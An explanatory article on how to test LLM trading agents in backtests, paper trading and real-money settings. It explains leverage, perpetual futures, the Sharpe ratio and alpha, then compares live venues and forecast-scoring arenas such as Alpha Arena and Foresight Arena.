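# Testing whether AI agents can trade: how to run trading evaluations and what their results show

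## What a trading test of an AI agent consists of

An AI trading agent is a program in which an AI model receives market data and decides what to buy and sell, without a person approving each trade. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a trading test, the agent trades for weeks or months with real or simulated money, and the testers measure how the account performed and how the agent behaved.

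Investors, and the companies that sell to them, run these tests to find out whether an agent could manage money. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) notes that thousands of agents funded by their users already trade. AI researchers are more interested in markets as a test that models can't memorize, because it depends on future prices. The questions in ordinary AI tests end up in the data that later models learn from.

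### One cycle

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is everything around the model (the prompt, data feed, tools, memory, decision schedule, risk limits and order handling). At a set time, the harness puts prices, the state of the account and often some news into a prompt. The model replies with a decision. The harness turns that into an order, which is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity, and sends it to an exchange or a simulator. If there is someone to trade with, the order "fills" at some price. The fill changes what the account holds, and the harness includes the account's new state in the next prompt.

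*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), a test with live prices and simulated money, uses simple arithmetic to turn the model's target allocation into trades. Suppose the account holds $5,000 in cash and 50 shares priced at $100, and the model's target is 60% in the stock. At the next price update the stock costs $110, so the account is worth $10,500. Sixty percent of that is $6,300, or 57.3 shares, so the harness buys 7.3 more. The simulator assumes that the whole order fills at $110 and doesn't move the price. That assumption is safer for Nvidia shares than for the prediction-market contracts in the same test, which pay out if a given event happens.

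*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists more ways that real orders go wrong: a risk check rejects the order, too little is on offer to fill it completely, or it times out. The model's reply can also be unusable. This happened at 4 of 4,394 steps in Wang's backtest (a test that replays past market data as if it were arriving now), each time with a small Llama model, and the harness left the portfolio unchanged.

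Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* contains the full log of a real trade. In October 2025, Nof1, a company that studies AI in financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency on the Hyperliquid exchange in a contest named Alpha Arena. One of Nof1's two stated goals was to shift AI research toward tests of this kind. Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model a prompt with prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news.

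On October 19, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259, and Bitcoin stood at $107,982.50. The model replied with an order to buy 0.62 Bitcoin, a short justification, a confidence score of 0.72, and a plan to take the profit at $111,000 or cut the loss at $106,361. The order filled at $108,026, which was $43.50, or 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent), worse than the price in the prompt. Traders call this gap slippage. Claude kept to its plan through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price crossed $111,000 and the position closed automatically at a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

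### Positions, leverage and costs

Claude's position was long, which means that the trader buys first and gains if the price rises. In a short position, the trader borrows something, sells it and buys it back later, gaining if the price falls. A trader who sells at $100 makes $10 by buying back at $90, or loses $10 by buying back at $110. A long position bought without borrowed money can lose only what it cost, while the loss on a short position has no limit because the price can keep rising.

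A market also has two prices at any moment, the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread. If these are $99.95 and $100.05, an agent that buys and immediately sells loses 10 cents, or 10 basis points, even if neither price changes. An agent that trades often pays the spread and the exchange's fees repeatedly. In Nof1's early trial runs, trading costs dominated the results because the models kept taking tiny gains that the fees erased.

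Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. With $1,000 and leverage of 10, a trader holds $10,000 worth of an asset, so a 5% rise earns $500, half the stake, and a 5% fall loses as much. Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the trader must keep a minimum of between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the asset. If the account drops below that, the exchange starts a forced liquidation, selling the position into the market before the stake runs out. A later price recovery then no longer helps the trader.

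Under the exchange's formula, a long position opened at $100 with leverage of 10 and the 1.25% minimum is liquidated at about $91.14. With leverage of 20, it is liquidated at $96.20, after a fall of only 3.8%. Claude's Bitcoin trade had leverage of 20, and the liquidation price in its log was $103,972, also 3.8% below the entry. Claude planned to exit before that, at $106,361. The leverage of 20 is relative to the deposit for that one trade. Across the whole account, Claude's positions totaled about 7.7 times its own money.

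The agents in Alpha Arena traded perpetual futures. An ordinary future fixes a price for a later date, and the contract's price meets the asset's current price, called the spot price, when that date arrives. A perpetual future has no end date, so a periodic payment between traders, known as the funding rate, usually keeps the two prices together (US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Federal Register, 2026). When the contract trades above the spot price, traders betting on a rise (the longs) pay those betting on a fall (the shorts), which attracts sellers and pushes the contract's price back down. When it trades below the spot price, the shorts pay the longs.

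FIA's *Perpetual futures contracts* (2025), an explainer from the futures industry's trade association, says that the crypto exchange BitMEX launched the product in 2016 and that payments every eight hours are typical outside the US. At a rate of 0.01%, a trader with a $1,000 stake and a $10,000 long position would pay $1 each time, or $3 a day, which is 0.3% of the stake.

### Measuring the result

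Return is the change in an account's value divided by its starting value. An account that goes from $10,000 to $12,000, down to $9,000 and back up to $10,800 has a return of 8%. Its maximum drawdown, the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low, is 25%, which the return alone doesn't show.

The Sharpe ratio tries to put return and risk into one number:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

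The Sharpe ratio is an agent's average return minus the risk-free return (what short-term government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which measures how much they vary. Suppose two agents both average 1% a month while safe debt pays 0.2%. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points for the first agent and 5 for the second, their ratios are 0.4 and 0.16. Multiplying by the square root of 12, the usual way to convert monthly ratios to yearly ones, gives roughly 1.4 and 0.55, so a Sharpe ratio means little without its time unit. Nof1's harness showed Claude a ratio of 0.026 when its account was up 23%, presumably because the harness measured returns over very short intervals. Even a correctly computed ratio has a wide margin of error when it covers only a few weeks or months.

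None of these numbers separates the effect of the agent's choices from the effect of the market's movement, which requires estimating exposure and alpha. If safe debt pays 2% and the stock market returns 12%, an agent with half its money in a broad stock fund and half in safe debt earns 7% without picking any stocks. Its exposure to the market, or beta, is 0.5. If an agent with that exposure earned 8%, the extra 1% is its alpha, the part of the return that exposure doesn't explain. In a year when the market falls 18% and safe debt still pays 2%, the same exposure gives −8%, so an agent that lost 6% has an alpha of +2%. Exposure can also be to a style, such as growth stocks, and estimating it from real returns takes care.

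An agent can also have a high alpha and still lose money. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 AI trading methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2025. The agent with the highest alpha, 278%, used the DeepSeek model. It lost 43% of its money and at one point was 97% below its peak. Yu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to large swings in a leveraged account. The swings probably had this effect because alpha is calculated from the average of many separate returns, which ignores compounding. For example, an account that loses 50% and then gains 60% has an average return of +5% but ends up with 20% less money.

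### Four questions that a result can answer

People tend to read several questions into one trading result:

1. Did the agent make money?
2. Did it choose well?
3. Did it follow its instructions and limits?
4. Does its result say anything about ability outside markets?

Claude's Bitcoin trade made money, and Claude kept to its exit plan through hundreds of chances to abandon it, so the answers to questions 1 and 3 are yes. It is much less clear whether buying was a good choice. Bitcoin rose 2.8% in those 16 hours, and an agent that chose between long and short by coin toss would have had a 50% chance of making the same profit. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck.

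Longer tests have the same problem. In Wang's replay of 2022, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 18.6%. All six models did better than that on average, but they held only 44% of their money in stocks. They seem to have been cautious by habit rather than by judgment, because they also held only 57% in stocks during the rally of 2026, when they trailed the fund. None of Wang's 91 runs (a run is one complete pass of an agent through a test) had an alpha distinguishable from chance.

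Yet the agents in that study were good at following rules. When Wang added a line to the prompt asking for 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The share was lower with the line than without it in all six pairs of runs. The agent's ability to follow rules matters more than its return to someone who already has a strategy and wants a program to carry it out.

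The early evidence on the fourth question is discouraging. Yu and colleagues compared the returns of 21 models on LiveTradeBench with their scores on LMArena, a public ranking of chat models by users' votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.05 for US stocks and −0.38 for the prediction market Polymarket. Success in one market didn't carry over to the other either. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the best stock return, 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket.

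This is weak evidence about general ability, though, because the test lasted 50 trading days and all 21 stock returns lay between 1.8% and 6.3%. A correlation near zero could mean that trading skill has nothing to do with general ability, or that 50 days of returns are mostly noise.

### From trading rules to public arenas

Computers were trading long before language models existed, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that financial firms already use many other algorithms for trading decisions. The simplest follow fixed rules, such as buying when a stock's recent average price rises above its longer-run average. Others learn from data, either by predicting returns from past prices or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards. Language models can also read the news and explain a decision in words. *FinMem* (2023) gave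 a language model a layered memory and a character profile with adjustable risk tolerance. *TradingAgents* (2024) imitated a trading firm, with analysts, traders and a risk team that debated before acting, and reported better returns and Sharpe ratios than conventional strategies. Both relied on past data, and *TradingAgents* left live trading to future work.

Those early profits are weak evidence that agents can trade today. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of this kind and found that the FinMem team had chosen the agent's risk setting by the return it earned in the test itself. They also cite a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks, where the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. In the 2025 cryptocurrency backtest by Yu and colleagues, FinMem lost 21% and TradingAgents lost 9%, while simply holding Bitcoin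 lost 8%, although both systems were originally built to trade stocks. From 2025 on, much of the attention moved to arenas, public contests in which several models trade the same market over the same days. In one of these, Alpha Arena, four of the six models ended with less than their starting $10,000, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced a continuing contest in both stocks and cryptocurrencies, and *AI-Trader* (2025) had agents carry out every step themselves, including the search for information. By September 2026, Yu and colleagues had tested the best methods from their backtest in simulated trading on live prices, and then given the best of those real money to trade.

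## Choosing between past data, simulated money and real money

A tester can run an agent on past prices (a backtest), on live prices with simulated money (paper trading) or on live prices with real money. They differ mainly in whether the future is unknown when the agent decides and in where the price of each trade comes from.

| | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the future unknown to the agent? | Not always, because the model or the data may contain it | Yes | Yes |
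| Who sets the fill price? | The tester, by assumption | A simulator that reads live quotes | The exchange |
| Can someone repeat the test later? | Yes | No | No |
| What does it cost? | Data and model calls | Model calls and months of waiting | The same, plus fees and any losses |
| What can't it show? | Whether the agent copes with a market nobody has seen yet | How the agent's own orders would move prices | How a much larger account would do |

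### Past data

Testers can rerun a backtest as often as they like, with a new prompt or a model released later. Backtests are also fast. Wang's agents made a decision once every five trading days, so a run covering most of a year took about 48 model calls. Only a backtest can show how today's agents would have traded during the 2020 crash.

Long tests matter because short ones tend to overstate how well a strategy performs. Early studies typically tested 3 to 8 stocks over a few months. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the reported advantages of language-model strategies largely disappeared in FINSABER, a backtest that covered more than 100 stocks over 20 years. Most researchers don't use the long price histories available to them. Xu and colleagues found ten studies with real prices and complete dates, and in eight of them the longest continuous test was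 shorter than a year.

But models' training data covers most of those 20 years. A model may have learned from that data how a stock did in 2022, and a poorly built harness can also leak news from after the simulated trading date. The safe choice is to use only the months after the model's training cutoff, but that makes the test period much shorter. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so a clean backtest of it in mid-November could cover only about five months.

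The tester also assumes how orders are filled in a backtest. In the simulator used in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), switching from realistic to ideal fills cut slippage costs by 94%. The version with ideal fills had the best returns of the main test cases, although the agent's judgment had not improved.

### Live prices, simulated money

In paper trading, the outcome doesn't exist yet, so it can't leak to the agent. Paper trading is also cheap. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes STEWARD, a system of several cooperating agents that traded a simulated $100,000 brokerage account for 102 trading days. The model calls cost $455, but the bigger drawback was that the test took five months.

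Live tests also tend to be short and to cover one kind of market because researchers have to wait for results. In DeepFund, a live test of nine models, only one made money. The result is clean, but it covers only 24 trading days, during which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%.

Some simulators fill orders more realistically than others. The broker Alpaca offers free paper accounts, and its *Paper Trading* lists what they leave out, including market impact, slippage from delays, regulatory fees and dividends. They will also fill an order much larger than the quantity on offer. Interactive Brokers' *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* explains that the broker has to simulate the exchange as well, so its prices can't match the real ones exactly. The crypto exchange Binance tells users in *Demo Mode for SPOT Trading* not to assume that a strategy that works in the demo will work on the live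 exchange. Alpaca recommends trying small amounts of real money. This is good advice, although Alpaca also benefits when users move from free paper accounts to real trading.

Simulators that researchers build themselves can be cruder than this. LiveTradeBench charges neither fees nor the bid-ask spread, and DeepFund charges no transaction fees, as Xu and colleagues point out. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) disclose similar gaps in the simulator of their company, DX Research Group (DXRG), which runs platforms for trading agents. The simulator charged no slippage or funding. It also liquidated leveraged positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would have, so some positions that survived a dip in the simulator would have been closed at a loss on the real exchange.

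Even so, paper trading exposes faults that replaying old prices cannot produce. During one 48-hour period on DXRG's platform, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without the exit orders meant to protect them.

### Days that happen once

A live test can't be rerun on the same days, whether the money is real or simulated. A tester can run several copies of an agent side by side, but a model released next year can't trade live on the days used for the current ranking, as Wang notes. If its return next spring differed from an older model's return this fall, the difference would mostly reflect changes in the market.

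As a partial remedy, Barton and colleagues saved 416 situations from their live platform, each with the agent's full prompt, and replayed them to three leading models. They scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best achievable result. All three models scored between 263 and 265 basis points, a statistical tie. The replay cost $8.25 for Qwen3.7 Plus and $203.61 for Claude Fable 5. DXRG, which mostly runs its own agents on the cheaper model, now repeats the replay whenever a new model comes out.

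The replay only tests isolated decisions, though. The new model starts each time from an account that another agent built, so it never has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices. Barton and colleagues accept that the scores don't show whether a model would make money in live trading. Once a model's training data include the saved days, it may also remember what the market did, as in any other backtest.

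### Real money

When agents trade real money, their orders are filled on an actual exchange and somebody bears the losses. In a 21-day DXRG contest in early 2026, users deposited 4,984 ether (Ethereum's currency) in 3,505 agent-run accounts and withdrew 4,589. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. The contest deliberately charged a harsh fee of 2.3% on every trade, so these losses are weak evidence of how the same agents would do on a cheaper exchange.

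Tests with real money risk real losses, so testers usually keep the accounts small and the tests short. Orders from a $10,000 account like those in Alpha Arena barely move the price of Bitcoin, so a fund with $100 million couldn't use even a good result to estimate the prices it would get. Using real money also doesn't make a good month any less likely to be luck.

### One benchmark in all three settings

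The most direct evidence of how well results in one setting predict results in the next comes from the crypto benchmark by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, who tested the same methods on past data, with simulated money and with real money. They started with 32 methods and compared them with buying and holding Bitcoin. Twenty-four were machine-learning methods that predict returns from past market data, two used reinforcement learning, three relied directly on a language model, and three were more elaborate agents, such as FinMem and TradingAgents.

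The backtest covered 2025, when Bitcoin lost 8%. Of the 24 machine-learning methods, 23 made money, while none of the other eight methods did.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues then ran 14 of the methods in paper trading on the OKX crypto exchange from June 4 to September 21, 2026, and the results largely reversed. All eight machine-learning methods had been profitable in the backtest, but only two made money in paper trading. The six methods that didn't use machine learning had all lost money in the backtest, and all six made money in paper trading. The median return fell from 36.0% to −9.8% for the machine-learning methods and rose from −29.9% to 13.2% for the others.

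GATs, a neural network that models how assets relate to one another, gained 71.7% in the 2025 backtest but lost 8.8% in paper trading, while Bitcoin rose. FinMem lost 21% in the backtest and gained 5.3% in paper trading. Anyone choosing between the two groups based on the 2025 results would have chosen the wrong one.

### A different market or different fills?

Either the new market or the new way of filling orders could have caused this reversal. To separate these possible causes, Yu, Zhou and colleagues also backtested the 14 methods on the same days as the paper trading, so a change in the market can't explain any gap between the two results.

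The gap between backtest and paper trading averaged 6.25 percentage points, and 10 of the 14 methods did better in paper trading, the opposite of what was expected. The median return of the machine-learning group fell by about 46 points between 2025 and the paper-trading period. Worse fills can explain little of a drop that size, so most of it must come from the change of period.

The market may not be the only reason for the difference. The backtest covered a full year and the paper trading three and a half months, so the two returns aren't directly comparable. Yu, Zhou and colleagues also tried four time frames, from 5 minutes to 4 hours, and took the best one into paper trading. The best of several settings usually does worse afterwards, because part of its lead was luck.

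The language models' setup changed too. In the 2025 backtest, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents traded Bitcoin contracts with leverage of 10, and the DeepSeek agent switched model versions partway through. In paper trading, the leverage was 2, and the harness capped their positions in four assets at a combined 60% of the account. An agent that loses 43% with leverage of 10 might do fine under the tighter limits without choosing better trades. Its recovery therefore can't show that language models suit the market of 2026, or that the backtest results understated their ability.

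Even on identical days, the gap reflects more than execution. Qwen had the largest gap, 26.4 points. It trailed Bitcoin badly in the backtest and beat it in paper trading, yet its paper orders filled within 2 basis points of the intended price on average, closer than any other method's. Delays don't explain the gaps either. FinMem and FinAgent, another agent, took almost nine minutes on average from decision to fill, against 19 seconds for the machine-learning methods. But across all 14 methods, the correlation between delay and gap size was only about 0.05.

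One likely reason is that language models sample their answers, so the same agent can make different trades on the same day. In Wang's stock backtests, two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Xu and colleagues recommend a cleaner comparison, in which the tester first keeps the record of trades fixed and changes only the costs. Here, the tester would take the orders from paper trading and price those same orders by the backtest's rules.

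### The real-money stage

Qwen and three machine-learning methods (LSTM, XGBoost and TRA) moved on to real money on August 24. Yu, Zhou and colleagues again ran all three tests over the same days, up to September 21.

| Return, August 24 to September 21, 2026 | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
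| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |

Only Qwen made money with real funds, and none of the four methods came close to the return from holding Bitcoin. Still, the three columns agree well, with Qwen first, TRA last and all four methods behind Bitcoin in each. Even the backtest, when run on the same days, ranked the methods in the same order as real trading. Four methods over four weeks is thin evidence, but it fits the earlier comparison, in which changing the period hurt results far more than changing the setting did.

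Paper trading predicted real-money results slightly better than the backtest did. Its returns differed from the real ones by an average of 2.9 points, against 3.2 for the backtest, though for Qwen the backtest return was closer. The improvement was larger for the Sharpe ratio, where the average error fell from 1.91 to 0.94, but a Sharpe ratio from four weeks of data is mostly noise.

Real fills were worse than paper fills. The average difference between intended and actual prices rose from about 3 to about 19 basis points, while the average delay grew only from 39 to 47 seconds. Yu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the worse fills are a plausible source of the remaining gap, and this may well be true for TRA, which lost another 3.9 points.

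Slippage is a poor explanation for Qwen, whose real orders filled about 11 basis points from the intended price. To lose 6.4% of the account that way, Qwen would have had to trade about 56 times the account's value in four weeks, with every order filling at a worse price than intended. If the 60% cap still applied, it would have had to build or close a full set of positions more than three times a day. Variation in the model's answers is at least as likely a cause.

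### Which test to run, and in what order

Testers should start with a backtest, but use it to find faults rather than to pick the most profitable agents. It quickly shows whether the agent sends usable orders, trades so often that fees would use up the account, or ignores its limits. It can also provide early evidence of whether the agent follows instructions, as it did for Wang's rule about holding cash. An agent that fails these checks isn't ready for a live test, but one that behaves as designed and loses money may still be worth testing live, since a cut based on profit in 2025 would have removed six of the eight methods that later gained on OKX.

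Paper trading should come next, with the model version, prompt and limits frozen. If it runs long enough, it is the cheapest fair test of whether the agent chooses well. The tester should run several identical copies of the agent at once to see how much their results differ, alongside a passive holding for comparison. Xu and colleagues advise writing down the benchmark, the main score and the permitted changes before the final test, and keeping the failed runs. Keeping failed runs is especially important with paper accounts, because a tester can quickly delete a bad one and open another.

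Real money comes last, and only for testers who want to know whether the agent can make money after real fills. The amount should be small at first, and a paper account should follow the same decisions on the same days, so that the difference between the two accounts' results measures only execution. If the real fills stay close to the simulated ones, the tester can raise the amount in steps and check the fills again each time.

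Paper trading is usually enough for researchers who want to compare models or relate trading to general ability. Models released after a test ends are hard to compare with earlier ones because they trade on different days. Researchers can keep at least one older model running in every new round, so that each new model can be compared with it over the same days.

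## Choosing a live market to test in

The choice of market can change the result of a live test. In Prediction Arena, a 57-day test with real money, six leading models lost between 16% and 30.8% on the prediction market Kalshi, while losses on its competitor Polymarket averaged 1.1%. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes the gap to scoring by profit, which also depends on the timing and size of each bet.

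### What makes a market usable

In any live market, nobody knows the outcome in advance. A test there also needs no human graders, since the final prices determine what each account is worth.

A market's other traders adapt, too. If an agent finds a profitable pattern, other traders may also find it and trade on it until it is no longer profitable. This keeps the test useful over time, but it also means that an agent's result depends on who else was trading at the time. Researchers at Stanford and Columbia found that retail users lost about $1.1 billion on Hyperliquid between March 2025 and June 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *Perpetual Futures Head to US Shores* (2026). An agent that only broke even there would have done better than retail users as a group.

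The harness also needs a way to send orders automatically. Hyperliquid's *Rate limits and user limits* allows a program to send up to 1,200 simple requests a minute from one IP address, which is plenty for agents that decide every two or three minutes. The smallest order is $10, according to hyperliquid-co's developer guide, *Endpoints*, so an agent with $200 can hold several positions and adjust them.

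Fees depend on the type of order. A taker order fills immediately against an existing offer, while a maker order waits for someone to accept it and usually costs less. At Hyperliquid's current taker rate of 0.045%, opening and closing Claude's Bitcoin trade from October 2025 would cost about $61. That is small compared with the $1,840 profit, but it is 0.6% of the account, because the exchange charges fees on the full leveraged position. Liquidity, the amount others offer to buy or sell near the current price, matters more as the account grows.

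The table compares five kinds of venue. The fees for Hyperliquid come from its *Fees* page, and the details for stock perpetuals come from trade[XYZ]'s documentation and its *Specification Index*, all as of late November 2026. Times are US Eastern.

| | Crypto perpetuals (Hyperliquid) | Stock perpetuals (trade[XYZ]) | Shares through a broker | Foreign exchange | Prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi) |
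|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per order | 0.045% taker, 0.015% maker | 0.09% taker, 0.03% maker; a tenth of that for some assets | Often no commission, but the spread and small regulatory fees | Mostly the spread | Varies by platform and contract |
| Hours | Always open | Always open, but with no outside share price from Friday 8 p.m. to Sunday 8:05 p.m. | Main session 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays | Sunday 5 p.m. to Friday 5 p.m. | Always open |
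| Leverage | 20 or more on Bitcoin | Up to 20 on Nvidia, Tesla and Apple, and 10 on many others | Optional and usually low | Often high | Usually none |
| Feedback | Within minutes | Within minutes | Within minutes, in trading hours | Within minutes, on weekdays | Prices move at once, but the outcome can take months |
| Can outsiders check the trades? | Yes | Yes | Only from records that the tester releases | Only from records that the tester releases | Yes on Polymarket; on Kalshi, only from the tester's records |
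| Who can use it? | Closed to the US and Ontario | A US version awaits approval | Most people, through a local broker | Most people, through a local broker | Depends on the country |

Testers can't legally use some venues, however suitable they are otherwise. According to Datawallet's *Is Hyperliquid Available in the USA?*, Hyperliquid's terms of use exclude US residents and US citizens living abroad. CoinPerps lists Ontario as excluded too. Access through another company's app may also be restricted. The crypto wallet MetaMask, for example, closes its perpetuals service to users in the US, the UK, Ontario and Belgium.

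Testers in the US now have other options. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved Bitcoin perpetuals in May 2026 and stock perpetuals in November, and the exchange Kraken offers regulated contracts on nine coins. *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid's US entry* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that Hyperliquid could get a US license in either of two ways but won't get a special exemption. *ICE Lines Up First Big Test of CFTC's US Perps Path* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the exchange company ICE and trade[XYZ] also plan a regulated US market.

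These rules may change again. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, and a group backed by the trading firm Citadel Securities are suing the CFTC. They argue that perpetuals are swaps and belong under a different regulator. Anyone planning a year-long test on a new US venue should have a second venue ready.

### Why Nof1 chose Hyperliquid

Nof1 said it ran Alpha Arena on crypto at Hyperliquid partly because the market never closes, so the testers could watch the agents continuously. Data are plentiful and easy to get, and Hyperliquid records trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can confirm that each trade happened as reported. Nof1 also found Hyperliquid fast, reliable and easy to connect to, and saw crypto as less tied to any one country or company.

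The public record matters most here because Nof1 ran the contest itself and wanted it to attract attention. The record proves that an account made certain trades, but not that a model chose them without help or that the operator had no other accounts that did worse. Nof1 also published the models' replies and the prompts containing the market data, but not the system prompt (the standing instructions). Outsiders have to trust that the published texts are complete.

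Round-the-clock trading provides less evidence than it seems to. With a decision every two or three minutes, each model made roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions in 17 days. But 443 of Claude's were to keep holding the same Bitcoin position. Those decisions provide a lot of evidence about whether Claude sticks to a plan, but only one data point on whether it picks good trades.

### Leverage, correlated coins and short contests

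Nof1 allowed leverage partly because Hyperliquid is built around it, and partly to speed up feedback and stress-test how the models manage risk. The claim that leverage speeds up feedback is only partly true. Stress-testing is a sound reason, because leverage gives an agent a chance to show whether it respects its limits.

Suppose a strategy earns an average of 0.1% a day without leverage, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%. With 10x leverage, the average becomes 1% and the standard deviation 30%, before fees. The average is one thirtieth of the standard deviation in both cases, and this ratio determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. Leverage makes the agents' account balances diverge faster, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to tell which agent is better. It can also end the test early if an account is liquidated.

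*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same coins as Alpha Arena, with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10% of the random accounts matched or beat the leading model's return midway through the competition, which was over 100% in ten days. With this much leverage, a return that high is weak evidence of skill.

Trading six coins doesn't help much either, because the major coins tend to move together. When crypto.news published Stephanie's article on November 20, 2026, five of Alpha Arena's six coins were on its price ticker, and all five were down between 3.1% and 4.2%. One day proves little, but the arithmetic shows why such days matter. If *n* equal positions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they spread risk only as well as this number of unrelated positions:

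*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

An agent that buys six coins with a correlation of 0.8 has made the equivalent of only 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent bets.

A short contest also tests models in only one set of market conditions. Around October 27, DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their starting money. Then the market turned and every model started losing, so a contest that ended a week earlier would have left a very different impression. Nof1 listed the short period among the first season's flaws. Testers can reduce this problem by running several rounds months apart, which adds more information than extra decisions within one round.

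### Stock contracts that trade on weekends

The products on trade[XYZ] are perpetual futures that follow share prices. Some people call them tokenized stocks, but the holder owns no shares. The products run on Hyperliquid's trading system, so they have the same public record and are open at all hours. They also let a tester include companies that are well covered in language models' training data, such as Nvidia and Apple.

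On weekdays, the contract follows outside share prices, which trade[XYZ] collects from the regular, early, late and overnight sessions. On weekends there are no outside prices, so the reference price moves gradually toward the prices at which people are trading the contract itself. If those prices stayed constant, the reference price would close about 63% of the gap in half an hour.

The exchange also limits how far the price can move, which for Nvidia is 5% in either direction. When the reference price gets close to the limit, the range moves with it, at most twice in each direction, so over a whole weekend the price can rise by at most 15.8% (1.05³ = 1.158) or fall by at most 14.3%. The S&P 500 contract can move only about 4% either way. While these limits apply, the exchange can't liquidate a position whose liquidation price lies outside them. If terrible news came out on a Saturday, an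 account could look healthier than it was until outside prices returned.

The crypto wallet Phantom warns its users that prices for these contracts can differ from the Nasdaq price, especially outside market hours. Weekend prices still seem to carry information, though. BigGo Finance's *Hyperliquid-Affiliated Group Urges CFTC to Approve Energy Perpetual Futures* (2026) describes research on crude oil perpetuals, which found that the weekend price was closer to the Sunday reopening price than Friday's close was on about 75% of weekends. The research comes from Hyperliquid's own advocacy group, which was asking the CFTC to approve such contracts.

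Testers who use stock perpetuals should start and end the test on a weekday, when the stock market is open. They should also report weekend trades separately, because an agent that profits from thin weekend trading may have no skill at picking stocks.

### Foreign exchange

In April 2026, an AI evaluation lab at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) started Agentic Trader, a test of ten models on live foreign exchange data. Each model started with $100,000 and had the same tools, data and leverage settings. The lab doesn't sell trading services, but it publishes its own rankings of AI models and plans to continue this test.

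HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) argues that live trading tests more than whether a model can give a correct answer. The model has to process new information, decide within a strict time limit and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. This is a good argument for using live markets, but it applies equally to stocks and crypto, and the announcement gives no specific reason for choosing currencies. It also doesn't make clear whether the $100,000 was real money.

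Currencies have two advantages for a test. Buying euros with dollars means selling dollars, so currencies can't all rise together the way stocks can in a strong market. An agent that buys by habit therefore benefits less from rising prices. Currencies also trade 24 hours a day, five days a week.

But major currency pairs usually move much less than cryptocurrencies, so traders often use high leverage, which makes returns noisy again. Bets on different pairs can also overlap. Agentic Trader included the euro, the pound and the yen, each against the dollar, so an agent that bet against the dollar in all three mostly made the same bet three times. The platform also offered the S&P index and precious metals, so a model could have made its "foreign exchange" profit from gold, and a ranking by total return wouldn't show this. A tester who wants to measure currency trading should leave out the other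 assets or report their results separately.

HKU's team says that six weeks captures only one set of market conditions. That is longer than Alpha Arena, but still short.

### Scoring forecasts instead of profits

A prediction market sells contracts on yes-or-no questions. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents roughly means that traders see a 60% chance. Because each contract settles as yes or no, which a share never does, the tester can ask the agent for a probability and score it directly, either alongside its profit or instead of it.

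The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. If the agent says 80% and the event happens, its score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the true chance is *q* and the agent says *p*, its expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part doesn't depend on the agent, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An agent therefore does best on average by reporting what it believes. Profit doesn't have this property. An agent with accurate probabilities can lose everything by betting too much on one question, and an agent with no insight can collect small profits for months by betting on near-certain events.

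Foresight Arena, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built at the Dubai company Devnull, uses this kind of scoring. Its agents don't trade at all. They forecast about seven Polymarket questions per round, chosen for high trading volume and current interest. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent combines its forecasts with a random secret and computes a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the forecasts. It records the hash on a public blockchain before a deadline.
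2. At the deadline, the system stores Polymarket's current prices.
3. Each agent publishes its forecasts and its secret. A program on the blockchain recomputes the hash, which would no longer match if the agent had changed anything.
4. When the events are settled, the program reads the outcomes from the same system that Polymarket uses and calculates the scores.

No agent can copy another's forecasts, because they stay hidden until the deadline has passed. The organizers can't quietly change a score either.

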